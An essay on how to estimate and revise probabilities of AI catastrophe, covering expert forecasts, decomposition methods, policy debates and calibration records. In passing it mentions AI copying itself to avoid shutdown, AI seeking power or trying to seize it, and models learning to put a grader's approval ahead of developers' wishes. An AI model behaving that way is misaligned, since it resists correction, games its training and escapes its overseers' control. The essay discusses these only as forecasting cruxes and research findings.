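In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4, so argument did not cause all of this small change.

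Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. These outcomes are broader than extinction, but the similar figures suggest that much of the dispute is about how fast change will come.

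The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The two groups often differed on which questions were good cruxes. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI had helped to create lethal technology or had tried to seize power.

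The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and were readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. For both groups, one very informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it means that a group's estimates are not independent judgements. The institute had also picked people because they disagreed, so 20 and 0.12 per cent cannot be taken as the views of most experts or most superforecasters.

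### Multiplying the steps

Another method is to split the question into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that plans and acts on its own. He gave an 80 per cent chance that there will be strong incentives to build it, a 40 per cent chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and a 65 per cent chance that some of the unsafe systems will then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of all four, which is about 14 per cent.

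Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival instead. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable any AI that tries. Destruction requires all four to fail:

P(destruction) = P(science allows it) × P(no ban) × P(bad goals) × P(oversight fails)

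Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier protections having failed. Someone who gives each of the four protections a 50 per cent chance of working gets a 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent, chance of destruction. An optimist who gives each a 90 per cent chance gets 0.01 per cent, and a pessimist who gives each a 10 per cent chance gets about 66 per cent. The pessimist's probability of failure for each protection is nine times the optimist's, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 9⁴, or 6,561, times the optimist's.

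Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. They reason that if there is a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI, anyone who puts the risk below 5 per cent must be at least 75 per cent confident that good goals or oversight will prevent destruction. The arithmetic is right, but their figure covers a few thousand years, and they count the loss of human autonomy as destruction. If oversight had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 3,000 years would be 95 per cent. Their 5 per cent therefore doesn't contradict a superforecaster's estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100.

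The way an estimate is divided into steps can change the result as much as the evidence does. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) starts with 50 per cent for each protection and then divides the possibilities differently.

| How the possibilities are divided | Calculation | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| The original four protections | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Half of all oversight needs well-behaved AI | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 | 9.4% |
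| A third needs well-behaved AI, and a third needs a ban | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.83 | 10.4% |
| One extra protection that nobody has thought of | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| Four extra protections that nobody has thought of | 0.5⁸ | 0.39% |

The highest estimate in the table is 27 times the lowest, even though no row adds any information about AI. In the second row, Grossi supposes that half of the possible oversight would use AI to watch other AI. If developers have failed to give AI good goals, that half is unavailable, so the chance that oversight works drops from 50 to 25 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that their 50 per cent was already the chance of successful oversight after alignment had failed. But someone who enters 50 per cent out of ignorance has no more reason to assign it to that chance than to the chance before accounting for the failure.

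The last two rows add a catch-all for unknown ways to survive. Grossi argues that nobody can say how many there are or how they would interact, so we canngive a number or a range for the overall risk, only a figure that depends on what we assume about the catch-all. He uses the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where we know the odds, and uncertainty, where we do not. There may also be unknown dangers, which in this model would make one of the four known protections less likely to work. A forecaster who adds unknown ways to survive without accounting for these dangers will therefore underestimate the risk.

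Grossi also points out that trying one protection can weaken another. If governments attempt a ban, funding for research on controlling AI dries up, and someone builds powerful AI anyway, oversight is less likely to work than if nobody had tried the ban. A forecaster can allow for this in the conditional probabilities, but only after thinking of it. The method is more useful for finding which step two people disagree about than for working out the correct probability.

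### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard all estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter by counting similar past cases, by deriving it from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a good forecasting record. They think the first two methods fail for AI, so the forecaster's record is the only remaining way to justify an estimate.

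A thought experiment shows how little a forecaster's record can reveal about rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with confidence under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

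This is a powerful objection to treating 1 per cent as meaningfully different from one in a million, but it applies less to an estimate of 20 per cent. If someone correctly gives a 20 per cent chance to each of fifty independent events, the chance that none happens is only about 1 in 70,000. An ordinary record would therefore soon expose a forecaster who generally exaggerated that much. It still could not show that the forecaster was right about AI because, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, we would not believe that aliens were about to land just because the person predicting it had a superb record on elections.

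They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change everything are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that some scoring rules penalise a forecaster without limit for giving zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report a higher figure. The first two points are good reasons for caution. The third is weaker, because a higher figure can be the right one for an unsure person. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the risk is practically nil, and otherwise thinks it is 5 per cent, should report 0.5 per cent. That is far above the risk this person thinks most likely, but it is the correct figure for calculating expected deaths.

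Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is political. They argue that a government owes people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a probability estimate nobody can justify is not a reason. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is defensible, but not everyone who bears the risk of an unrestricted technology has agreed to that principle.

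A single probability of disaster is hard to use as a guide to policy, even if it is accurate. A forecaster may give a low figure because they expect governments and companies to work hard on safety, so it would be a mistake to cut that work because the figure is low. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. If an inspection scheme would lower the risk from 4 to 3 per cent, the government should weigh that one-point reduction against the scheme's cost. Two forecasters might agree on the reduction while disagreeing about the total risk.

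### When the answer depends on the framework

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the unreliability of these estimates to a lack of evidence and theory, which more research might supply. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have the same problem. It calls a probability *canonical* if the evidence forces all reasonable frameworks towards roughly the same value, as astronomers' observations do for asteroid strikes. It claims that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because the evidence does not change the estimates people start with.

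Suppose there are two theories of advanced AI. One gives a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other 1 per cent. Ann thinks the dangerous theory is eight times as likely as the safer one, and Ben thinks the reverse. Their overall estimates are:

Ann: (8/9 × 50%) + (1/9 × 1%) ≈ 45%

Ben: (1/9 × 50%) + (8/9 × 1%) ≈ 6%

If everything they observe is equally likely under both theories, the likelihood ratio is 1, and they can watch AI for decades without either figure moving. Evidence that favours one theory by a factor of 4 does move them:

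| Evidence | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fits both theories equally | 45% | 6% |
| Four times as likely under the safer theory | 34% | 2.5% |
| Four times as likely under the dangerous theory | 49% | 17% |
| Three independent results, each four times as likely under the safer theory | 6% | 1% |

One such result narrows the gap between them from 38 points to 31. Three results pointing the same way narrow it to about five. So the essay's conclusion depends on whether the ratios are close to 1.

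The essay explains the starting odds using algorithmic information theory, which measures a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. Each extra bit halves the theory's starting probability. The length depends on the programming language, just as a recipe is shorter for a cook who already has a word for "sauté". If the dangerous theory is three bits shorter in Ann's language and the safer one is three bits shorter in Ben's, Ann starts with odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the dangerous theory and Ben with 8 to 1 against it. The length of the program needed to translate between their languages limits how far apart their odds can be, so the essay does not imply that all estimates are equally good.

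It adds that people may read the same event in opposite ways. If a new model discovers many serious security flaws, Ann may conclude that AI is outrunning our ability to control it, while Ben may expect the scare to prompt regulation in time. If each sees the news as favouring their own theory by a factor of 4, Ann's estimate rises to 49 per cent and Ben's falls to 2.5 per cent, so the new evidence pushes them further apart. However, Ben's reading depends on governments introducing regulation, which anyone can check a year or two later. If they don't, he should reverse the reduction in his estimate.

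Everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics can also help distinguish the theories. Anyone can add a safe or a disastrous ending to an account of present AI, but the account may fit one ending much better. If experiments show that training makes models put their grader's approval ahead of their developers' wishes, anyone predicting a safe ending has to explain what will stop stronger models from acting on that priority. Existing knowledge of how companies find and fix faults might provide an explanation, or show that there isn't a good one. Evidence will rarely be exactly as likely under one theory as under another, though the adversarial collaboration suggests that people will still disagree widely after seeing much of the evidence due by 2030.

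The essay also objects to defining the catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some writers do. No finite record could establish such a loss, because humanity might always recover later, and the essay proves that any workable test for permanent loss must misclassify some possible futures. This is a serious problem for that definition, but a narrower one avoids it. For example, any survivors in 2100 could check whether AI had reduced the population below 5,000.

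### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

To address the first problem, the essay proposes that people with rival theories agree beforehand on a *precursor*, an observable event that must happen before a catastrophe could. Its example is an AI that acquires $100 million of computing power illegally and without human help. They must also agree whether the event should raise or lower their estimates, or they will each interpret it to suit themselves.

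This proposal is sensible, but the same arithmetic shows that it may narrow a disagreement only slightly. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that the precursor has a 30 per cent chance of appearing by 2030 if the dangerous theory is true and a 5 per cent chance if the safer one is. If it appears, the likelihood ratio is 6. Ann's estimate rises to 49 per cent and Ben's to 22, and the gap between them shrinks from 38 points to 27. If it doesn't appear, Ann's estimate falls to 43 per cent and Ben's to 5, and the gap hardly changes. Ann thinks there is a 27 per cent chance that the precursor will appear, and Ben thinks there is an 8 per cent chance. If they use the average of these two probabilities, they should expect the gap to shrink by only about 6 per cent.

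That is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute found for its best crux. The figures in this example are invented, so the match proves nothing, but they show how a well-chosen question can still close little of a gap on average, because the answer that would bring people together is one they think unlikely. A better precursor would be one that the theory predicting danger makes very likely to appear soon, since its absence would then also be informative. Someone who expects the first visible sign of trouble to come shortly before the catastrophe cannot offer such a precursor, and should admit that years without visible trouble will not change their mind.

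Several precursors would be more informative than one, provided they were not all signs of the same thing. Agreeing in advance on how to interpret each result would also make it harder for Ben to decide later that a frightening result was reassuring, a benefit the averages leave out.

### Does ignorance favour safety?

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels when their eras began. He considers extinction a distant possibility, but says the same of every other future one could describe. He concludes that people should not be impressed by arguments that extinction will happen and "should take the plunge".

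Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but that would not make the chance 1 per cent, because the items are not equally likely and anyone can make the list longer.

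Alexander is right that ignorance about AI is not evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger either. His rule for complete ignorance, which is to give a claim a probability of 50 per cent, cannot be applied to every possible outcome at once. AI might destroy humanity, leave it much as it is, or make it far better off. Someone who knew nothing about these outcomes could not give each of them 50 per cent, because only one can happen and the probabilities would add up to 150 per cent. Alexander does not use the rule for AI. After thinking about the question at length, he puts the chance of extinction at 33 per cent, and he asks Cowen to give a number and defend it.

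Alexander's reply leaves one of Cowen's arguments unrefuted. It is easier to describe how things could be destroyed than how they could hold together, so the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become. If so, Cappelen and colleagues' method may overstate the risk, since it asks for an account of how humanity would survive and treats the difficulty of giving one as a sign of danger. People in 1450 could not have explained how society would adapt to the printing press. Cowen's argument is a reason to lower a high estimate somewhat, but it does not establish how low the estimate should be. "Distant" could mean one in a million or, as Alexander points out, one in three, and whether to go ahead with developing AI depends on which it is.

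## When expected revision should change a forecast, and by how much

Someone can be almost certain that researchers will revise a theory of AI and have no idea what will replace it. Whether the expected revision should change a forecast depends on how the forecast uses the theory. Two of the eight cases in the table below have two rows each because one forecast survived and another failed in each case.

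### The eight cases compared

| Case | Forecast | Part revised | Did the forecast depend on it? | How the forecast moved | Could anyone have seen the error coming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned theories: reflection | How much light glass reflects | The ether | No | It didn't | There was no error |
| Abandoned theories: ether drift | The Earth's motion will affect measurements of light | The ether | Yes | The expected effect was absent | Partly, because evidence for the ether was indirect |
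| Safety calculations: the atmosphere | No bomb will ignite the air | The theory of nuclear forces | Hardly | It didn't | There was no error |
| Safety calculations: Castle Bravo | A yield of 5 or 6 megatons | The yield calculation, though the faulty step is disputed | Yes | Up to 15 megatons | Not its size, but the designers could have worked out a maximum |
| Scaling laws | The best model size for a given amount of compute | The balance between model size and data | Yes | Towards smaller models and more data | Partly, because two of the 2020 equations conflicted at large scale |
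| AI in mathematics | Test scores and dates of solutions | The belief that problems hard for people are hard for AI | Yes | Mostly earlier | Partly, once several misses had gone the same way |
| Timeline model | The date of an automated coder | How much AI speeds up research | Yes | Later, then earlier | An error was likely, but its direction was not clear |
| Misaligned AI | Capable AI will seek power at our expense | How developers build AI and where its goals come from | Disputed | Hardly at all among its main supporters | Partly, because the arguments assumed a particular design |
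| Tests of present models | A model that passes will behave well elsewhere | The explanation of its good behaviour | Yes | Towards more misbehaviour | Yes, with a test on which the explanations disagree |
| Human extinction | The chance of extinction by 2100 | Little so far | Unknown | Hardly at all | Nobody can say yet |

Nearly every forecast that changed had relied on assumptions or extrapolations rather than measurements. Past revisions should therefore lower confidence in a forecast when it depends on a part of the theory that nobody has tested directly and earlier revisions of that part have changed similar forecasts a lot. Forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive meet both conditions, because the AI Futures Project has to estimate how strongly AI speeds up research, and new estimates have moved its forecast dates by years.

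Expected revision should not change a forecast that would come out much the same under any likely replacement theory. Forecasters can check this by recalculating with the doubtful part replaced by the most different version that anyone seriously defends. In the AI Futures Project's simplest calculation, the date hardly depends on the coding speed-up that an automated coder needs, but depends heavily on how fast the speed-up is growing. A forecaster who expects revisions only to the first estimate can therefore largely ignore them. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider included this kind of check in their argument when they asked what would happen if Hawking radiation did not exist.

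Revision can also support a forecast if researchers change the premises for independent reasons and keep reaching the same conclusion. When other researchers corrected the faulty third method in DeepMind's 2022 scaling paper, the method's answer agreed with the other two. That should have made people more confident in the shared answer, because the correction could easily have produced a different one.

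A fresh analysis supports a forecast only if it could have reached a different conclusion. Suppose it would confirm the forecast 95 per cent of the time if the forecast is right and 30 per cent of the time if it is wrong. A confirmation then favours the forecast by a factor of about 3. If the analysts would find a way to confirm it 95 per cent of the time in either case, the factor is 1. Collier complains that theories of misaligned AI resemble the second case, because their supporters changed their reasons and kept the conclusion.

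### Why expecting a revision gives no direction

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will behave dangerously in some situation, and researchers are about to run a test. The test gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 20 per cent if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a positive result would raise the credence to 63 per cent and a negative result would lower it to 10 per cent. The forecaster should expect a positive result with a probability of 38 per cent, so the average of the two later credences is:

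(0.38 × 63%) + (0.62 × 10%) ≈ 30%

This is the credence the forecaster started with, and the match is not a coincidence. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, prove that it holds for any experiment. Let f(θ) be the present probability of some value θ, g(x|θ) the probability of result x if θ is the true value, and h(x) the overall probability of x. After result x, Bayes' rule gives θ a probability of f(θ)g(x|θ)/h(x). The average over all possible results is:

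Σ [f(θ) g(x|θ) / h(x)] × h(x) = f(θ) × Σ g(x|θ) = f(θ)

The h(x) cancels and the probabilities of all the possible results add up to 1, so the average revised probability equals the current one. People can expect to learn something from an experiment, but in Hammitt and Shlyakhter's words they "cannot know what to expect to learn". Someone who puts a risk at 5 per cent, but expects on average to put it at 10 per cent after researchers revise the theory, should put it at 10 per cent now.

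The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule, the reflection principle. In the version Spohn (2023) sets out, a person's present credence in a claim, supposing that their later credences will be P₁, should equal the credence P₁ gives that claim. The rule is sensible only if the later credences will be reasonable. For example, a forecaster who expects to get carried away by the excitement around a new model has no reason to adopt those later credences now.

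The mathematics does limit how *narrow* a forecaster's range can be. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give the relation in terms of variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread:

variance now = expected variance later + variance of the later central estimate

If a forecaster's date for a milestone has a standard deviation of 3 years now, and next year's evidence will reduce that to 2, the forecaster should expect the central date to move by about √(9 − 4), or 2.2 years, earlier or later. A forecaster who gives a standard deviation of one year but expects the central date to move by two is inconsistent. Frequent large revisions are therefore a reason to doubt that a forecaster's range is wide enough, even when they are no reason to move its centre.

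Early projections of sea-level rise probably gave ranges that were too narrow. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* reports that assessments of future sea-level rise have diverged in recent decades as researchers improved their models, an effect known as negative learning. A single surprising result can reasonably leave people less certain, but evidence should reduce the variance on average. If better science keeps widening the range, the early ranges left out some of the uncertainty.

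### When a known bias does give a direction

The averaging rule applies to forecasters who have already used everything they know, including their own track record. If that record shows a bias they haven't corrected, they can predict which way better evidence will move their forecast, and they should move it in that direction now.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to accepting untrue claims. If such an official calls a claim 90 per cent likely, this record is a reason to lower the figure before any new evidence arrives.

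Forecasters can be overconfident without consistently erring in one direction. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite research showing that financial analysts significantly overestimate how fast company earnings will grow, which is a reason to lower the next such forecast. By contrast, Shlyakhter found that many American forecasts of energy use in 1990 missed by far more than their stated ranges allowed, but the errors were split roughly evenly between too high and too low. An energy planner who knew this record should have widened the next range without moving its centre.

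The forecasts of AI in mathematics look more like the analysts' errors, because most of the forecasts that missed badly were too cautious. Suppose, for example, a group has made 20 independent forecasts of 10 per cent and 6 of the events have happened. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of 6 or more would be about 1 per cent. The group's next forecast of 10 per cent should probably be raised closer to 30 per cent, but not all the way, because 6 out of 20 may be partly luck.

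It is hard to tell how far a bias extends. Forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated green hydrogen in the same tournament. Lifland made his dates later than his model's because the previous model had been too aggressive, but the next error was in the opposite direction. Correcting for past bias is safest when the new question resembles the old ones and the old errors were numerous and had separate causes. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, weather forecasters are well calibrated because they predict many similar events and soon learn the outcomes. That advantage partly extends to forecasts of next year's test scores but not to forecasts of extinction.

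### Theories that nobody has stated

A forecaster who has weighed every known theory still has to allow for unknown ones, which are grouped together as the catch-all hypothesis. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) explains why many philosophers distrust this hypothesis. Someone who has never heard of short stories might receive a wrapped book and wonder whether it contains a novel or poems. Standard Bayesian theory requires the probabilities of all the possibilities to add up to 1, so this person needs a credence in "something else". But they have nothing to base it on, because the catch-all contains no specific claims they could assess. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon spoke of the "utter intractability" of its probability.

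Some philosophers respond by assigning probabilities only among the theories already proposed. Others give the catch-all an indefinite probability or none. De Canson thinks neither approach is necessary. On her account, people who discover a new possibility are learning to distinguish things they had grouped together, as when the reader of the wrapped book divides "something else" into short stories and whatever remains.

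Even if she is right, a forecaster needs two numbers for the catch-all: how likely it is, and how likely the outcome would be if it were true. The first is sometimes possible to estimate from how often researchers in the field have replaced their theories. The second is harder, but the first already sets limits on the answer. If the catch-all has probability c, and the known theories give an average risk of r, then:

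(1 − c) × r ≤ total risk ≤ (1 − c) × r + c

With a 20 per cent catch-all and an average risk of 5 per cent across the known theories, the total risk lies between 4 and 24 per cent. The gap between these limits always equals the probability assigned to the catch-all. Anyone who wants a more precise figure must make some assumption about what the unknown theories would imply. The formula for flawed safety arguments has the same weakness.

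The catch-all is also hard to update. Suppose the known theories together have a credence of 90 per cent, and an event occurs that had only a 1 per cent chance under them. If the event had a 5 per cent chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's credence rises from 10 to 36 per cent, and if it had a 50 per cent chance, to 85 per cent. A big surprise is therefore a reason to suspect that every known theory is wrong, but nobody can calculate exactly how strong that reason is.

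One rule philosophers have proposed for when a new theory arrives, called reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between old credences. Someone who thought a novel twice as likely as poems should still think so after hearing of short stories. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefansson argue that there is no general notion of conservative belief change in such cases, because a new possibility can bear on the old ones.

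For example, a forecaster who assumes that models can learn mathematics only from human proofs might give a 20 per cent chance that AI will solve a famous mathematical problem before 2030 and an 80 per cent chance that it will take longer. A colleague then points out that a computer can check proofs, so a model could also learn from its own attempts. The forecaster had never thought of this. Both outcomes are still possible, but an early solution is now more likely, so keeping the old ratio of 1 to 4 would be a mistake.

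Defenders have tried to repair the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, treats changing which possibilities a person recognises and then assigning credences to them as separate steps, and argues that philosophers need a theory of the first before they can judge a rule for the second. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slight doubts about their original credences may drop them for a different set when a new possibility appears.

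Forecasters mostly have to decide how to respond earlier, when they *expect* a new theory but don't yet know what it is. Stefansson, in a talk based on joint work with Steele, argues that this case is more tightly constrained, because rationality places "surprisingly strict constraints" on how people can expect themselves to respond. The averaging rule suggests why. If a forecaster believes that future theories will mostly make AI look more dangerous, the forecast should already reflect that belief. Forecasters can use such constraints to find inconsistencies in their beliefs, but not to work out a probability they don't already have.

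### How far to widen a range

Widening a range is often easier to justify than moving it, because scientists have long records of how often their stated errors were too small. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with newer, more precise ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the new results fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones, compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected if the stated errors had been right and normally distributed.

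Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well until 1973, but more accurate ones have since differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. The six presumably shared an error that comparing them could not reveal, and the AI Futures Project's three methods might also share one.

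Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, turned records like these into a correction. In three sets of physics data, between 15 and 30 per cent of the old values missed by more than two stated standard deviations, where a normal curve predicts 5 per cent. About 5 per cent missed by more than four, roughly 700 times as many as a normal curve predicts. The correction assumes that the true standard deviation is larger than the stated one by an unknown factor, and a number u describes how large that factor tends to be. For u of at least 1 and misses of at least three stated standard deviations, the chance of a miss larger than x is roughly:

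e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

| | Chance of missing by more than two standard deviations | Multiple needed for a 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stated errors are right (u = 0) | 5% | 1.96 |
| Typical of physical measurements (u = 1) | About 25% | 3.8 |
| Typical of population and energy projections (u = 3) | Almost 50% | About 8 |

Even the bottom row may understate the energy forecasters' errors. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) leaves out 144 of 544 energy projections because they had missed by more than 100 times the stated error, which Shlyakhter thought could not be due to uncertainty about the model's inputs. A forecaster worried about using the wrong model altogether would want those cases included.

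Forecasters didn't necessarily get better at judging their own uncertainty as the date approached, either. The US government's 1987 projections for 1990 were somewhat more accurate than its 1983 projections, but their stated ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell far outside them about as often. Similarly, physicists' measurements of how long a free neutron survives became more accurate over the years, but their errors didn't shrink relative to the uncertainties they stated.

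The correction can change an AI forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster expects some milestone in 2034, with a standard deviation of 2 years. A normal curve gives a 95 per cent range from 2030 to 2038. With u = 1 the range runs from about 2026 to 2042, and with u = 3 from about 2018 to 2050. Part of the last range has already passed, so the forecaster would have to redistribute the probability from those years over the others. Before that adjustment, the chance of arrival by 2030 rises from about 2 per cent to 12 per cent with u = 1 and to nearly 25 per cent with u = 3. The chance of arrival after 2038 rises by the same amount. An expected revision can therefore matter a great deal to someone preparing for an early date, even when its direction is unknown.

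Shlyakhter's own example was a rise in sea level of more than 150 centimetres by 2050. Under one climate model, the chance of this was about 5 in a million. Correcting the forecast with u = 1, which he chose as a low estimate because nobody had a record of past sea-level forecasts, raised the chance to 1.8 per cent, or 3,400 times as much. The exact multiple is doubtful. He quotes the model's projection as 33 centimetres with an error of 32. If that error is one standard deviation, a normal curve gives a chance of about 1 in 8,000, and the correction raises it to about 3 per cent, or some 240 times as much. Either way, the correction turns an almost impossible outcome into a risk that a coastal city ought to consider.

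Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, tested stated errors on a much larger scale, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity, x₁ and x₂, with stated errors u₁ and u₂, and calculated how many combined errors lay between them:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

| Measurements | More than 2 errors apart | More than 5 errors apart | Multiple needed for a 95% range |
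|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

The constants come from a small extra set of seven quantities, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. Physicists care about these more than almost any others, yet the stated errors for them were among the least reliable. In the bottom row, laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Bailey thinks expectations may hide large disagreements in other fields, since scientists check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. In physics, measurements published close together in time also agreed better than those published years apart. People who forecast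 AI read each other's estimates too, so the spread among those estimates may understate how wrong they could all be.

Some errors had causes that nobody would have thought to list. For five years, physicists at a collider near Geneva did not realise that current leaking from a local electric railway was disturbing their measurements of a particle's mass. Skill helped only with some kinds of measurement. The six national laboratories with the most experience stated their errors far more reliably than others for quantities such as length and mass, but their chemical measurements, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, had nearly as many extreme errors as everyone else's. Superforecasters' weak record on AI in 2022 fits the same pattern.

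These studies are good evidence that experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, but only a rough guide to how much wider a range for AI should be. The electron's charge stays the same even when a measurement of it is wrong, whereas AI progress depends on what people decide to do. Shlyakhter warned that data on past misunderstandings cannot prevent a misunderstanding of a very different situation. His projections of population and energy are the closest comparison because they also concern a changing society. A multiple near the upper end is therefore a more sensible starting point for AI dates than the 3.5 from medicine. Forecasters who have already widened their range should not widen it again.

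### One forecast worked through

A multiple of this kind suits a date or a quantity. For the probability of a single event, such as a disaster, the usual tool is an average over theories, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the current theory gives a 5 per cent risk of some disaster and has a 50 per cent chance of being right about the parts that matter. If it is wrong, researchers will replace it with one of several successors, which give an average risk of 10 per cent. The total is:

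(0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 7.5%

If the successor theories give an average of 1 per cent instead, the revised forecast is 3 per cent. The same chance of replacement can therefore raise the forecast by half or cut it by two-fifths.

| Chance of replacement | Successors average 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 50% | 3% | 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 5% | 9% | 17% |

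If the current theory gives an event a 5 per cent probability and its possible successors also average 5 per cent, the chance that the theory will be replaced makes no difference to the forecast. A forecaster who argues only that the theory will probably be replaced has not shown that the forecast should change, because the argument leaves out what the successors would predict.

The calculation applies to the risk *according to the theory*. If the forecaster's 5 per cent already allows for the possibility that the theory is wrong, using the formula would count that doubt twice. People who publish a probability seldom explain whether it includes this allowance, so it is worth asking before adjusting their number.

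A forecaster can estimate the average forecast of the successor theories by looking at rival theories that already have supporters, or at which way earlier revisions moved similar forecasts. The forecaster can also check how the current theory's most doubtful assumption affects its forecast. If the theory gives a low risk only because it assumes that companies will notice problems in time, and that assumption is the one most likely to fail, the successors will probably give a higher risk.

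Some forecasters might prefer a neutral assumption, for example that a successor theory is equally likely to triple the odds of disaster or to divide them by three. A 5 per cent risk would then become either 13.6 or 1.7 per cent under the successor. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the current theory is replaced, the overall forecast would rise from 5 to 6.3 per cent, while a forecast of 90 per cent would fall to 88. This pull towards 50 per cent may be reasonable, but it results from assuming that revisions multiply or divide the odds. If successors were equally likely to add or subtract 3 percentage points, both forecasts would stay the same.

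If a forecaster has no good reason to prefer one average to another, it may be more honest to give a range, here 3 to 7.5 per cent, than a single number. The paper on sea-level projections cites researchers who take this view of their own field because experts' knowledge is compatible with too many different probability functions. But the forecaster still has to choose the ends of the range, and has no better reasons for choosing 3 and 7.5 than for choosing the averages behind them.

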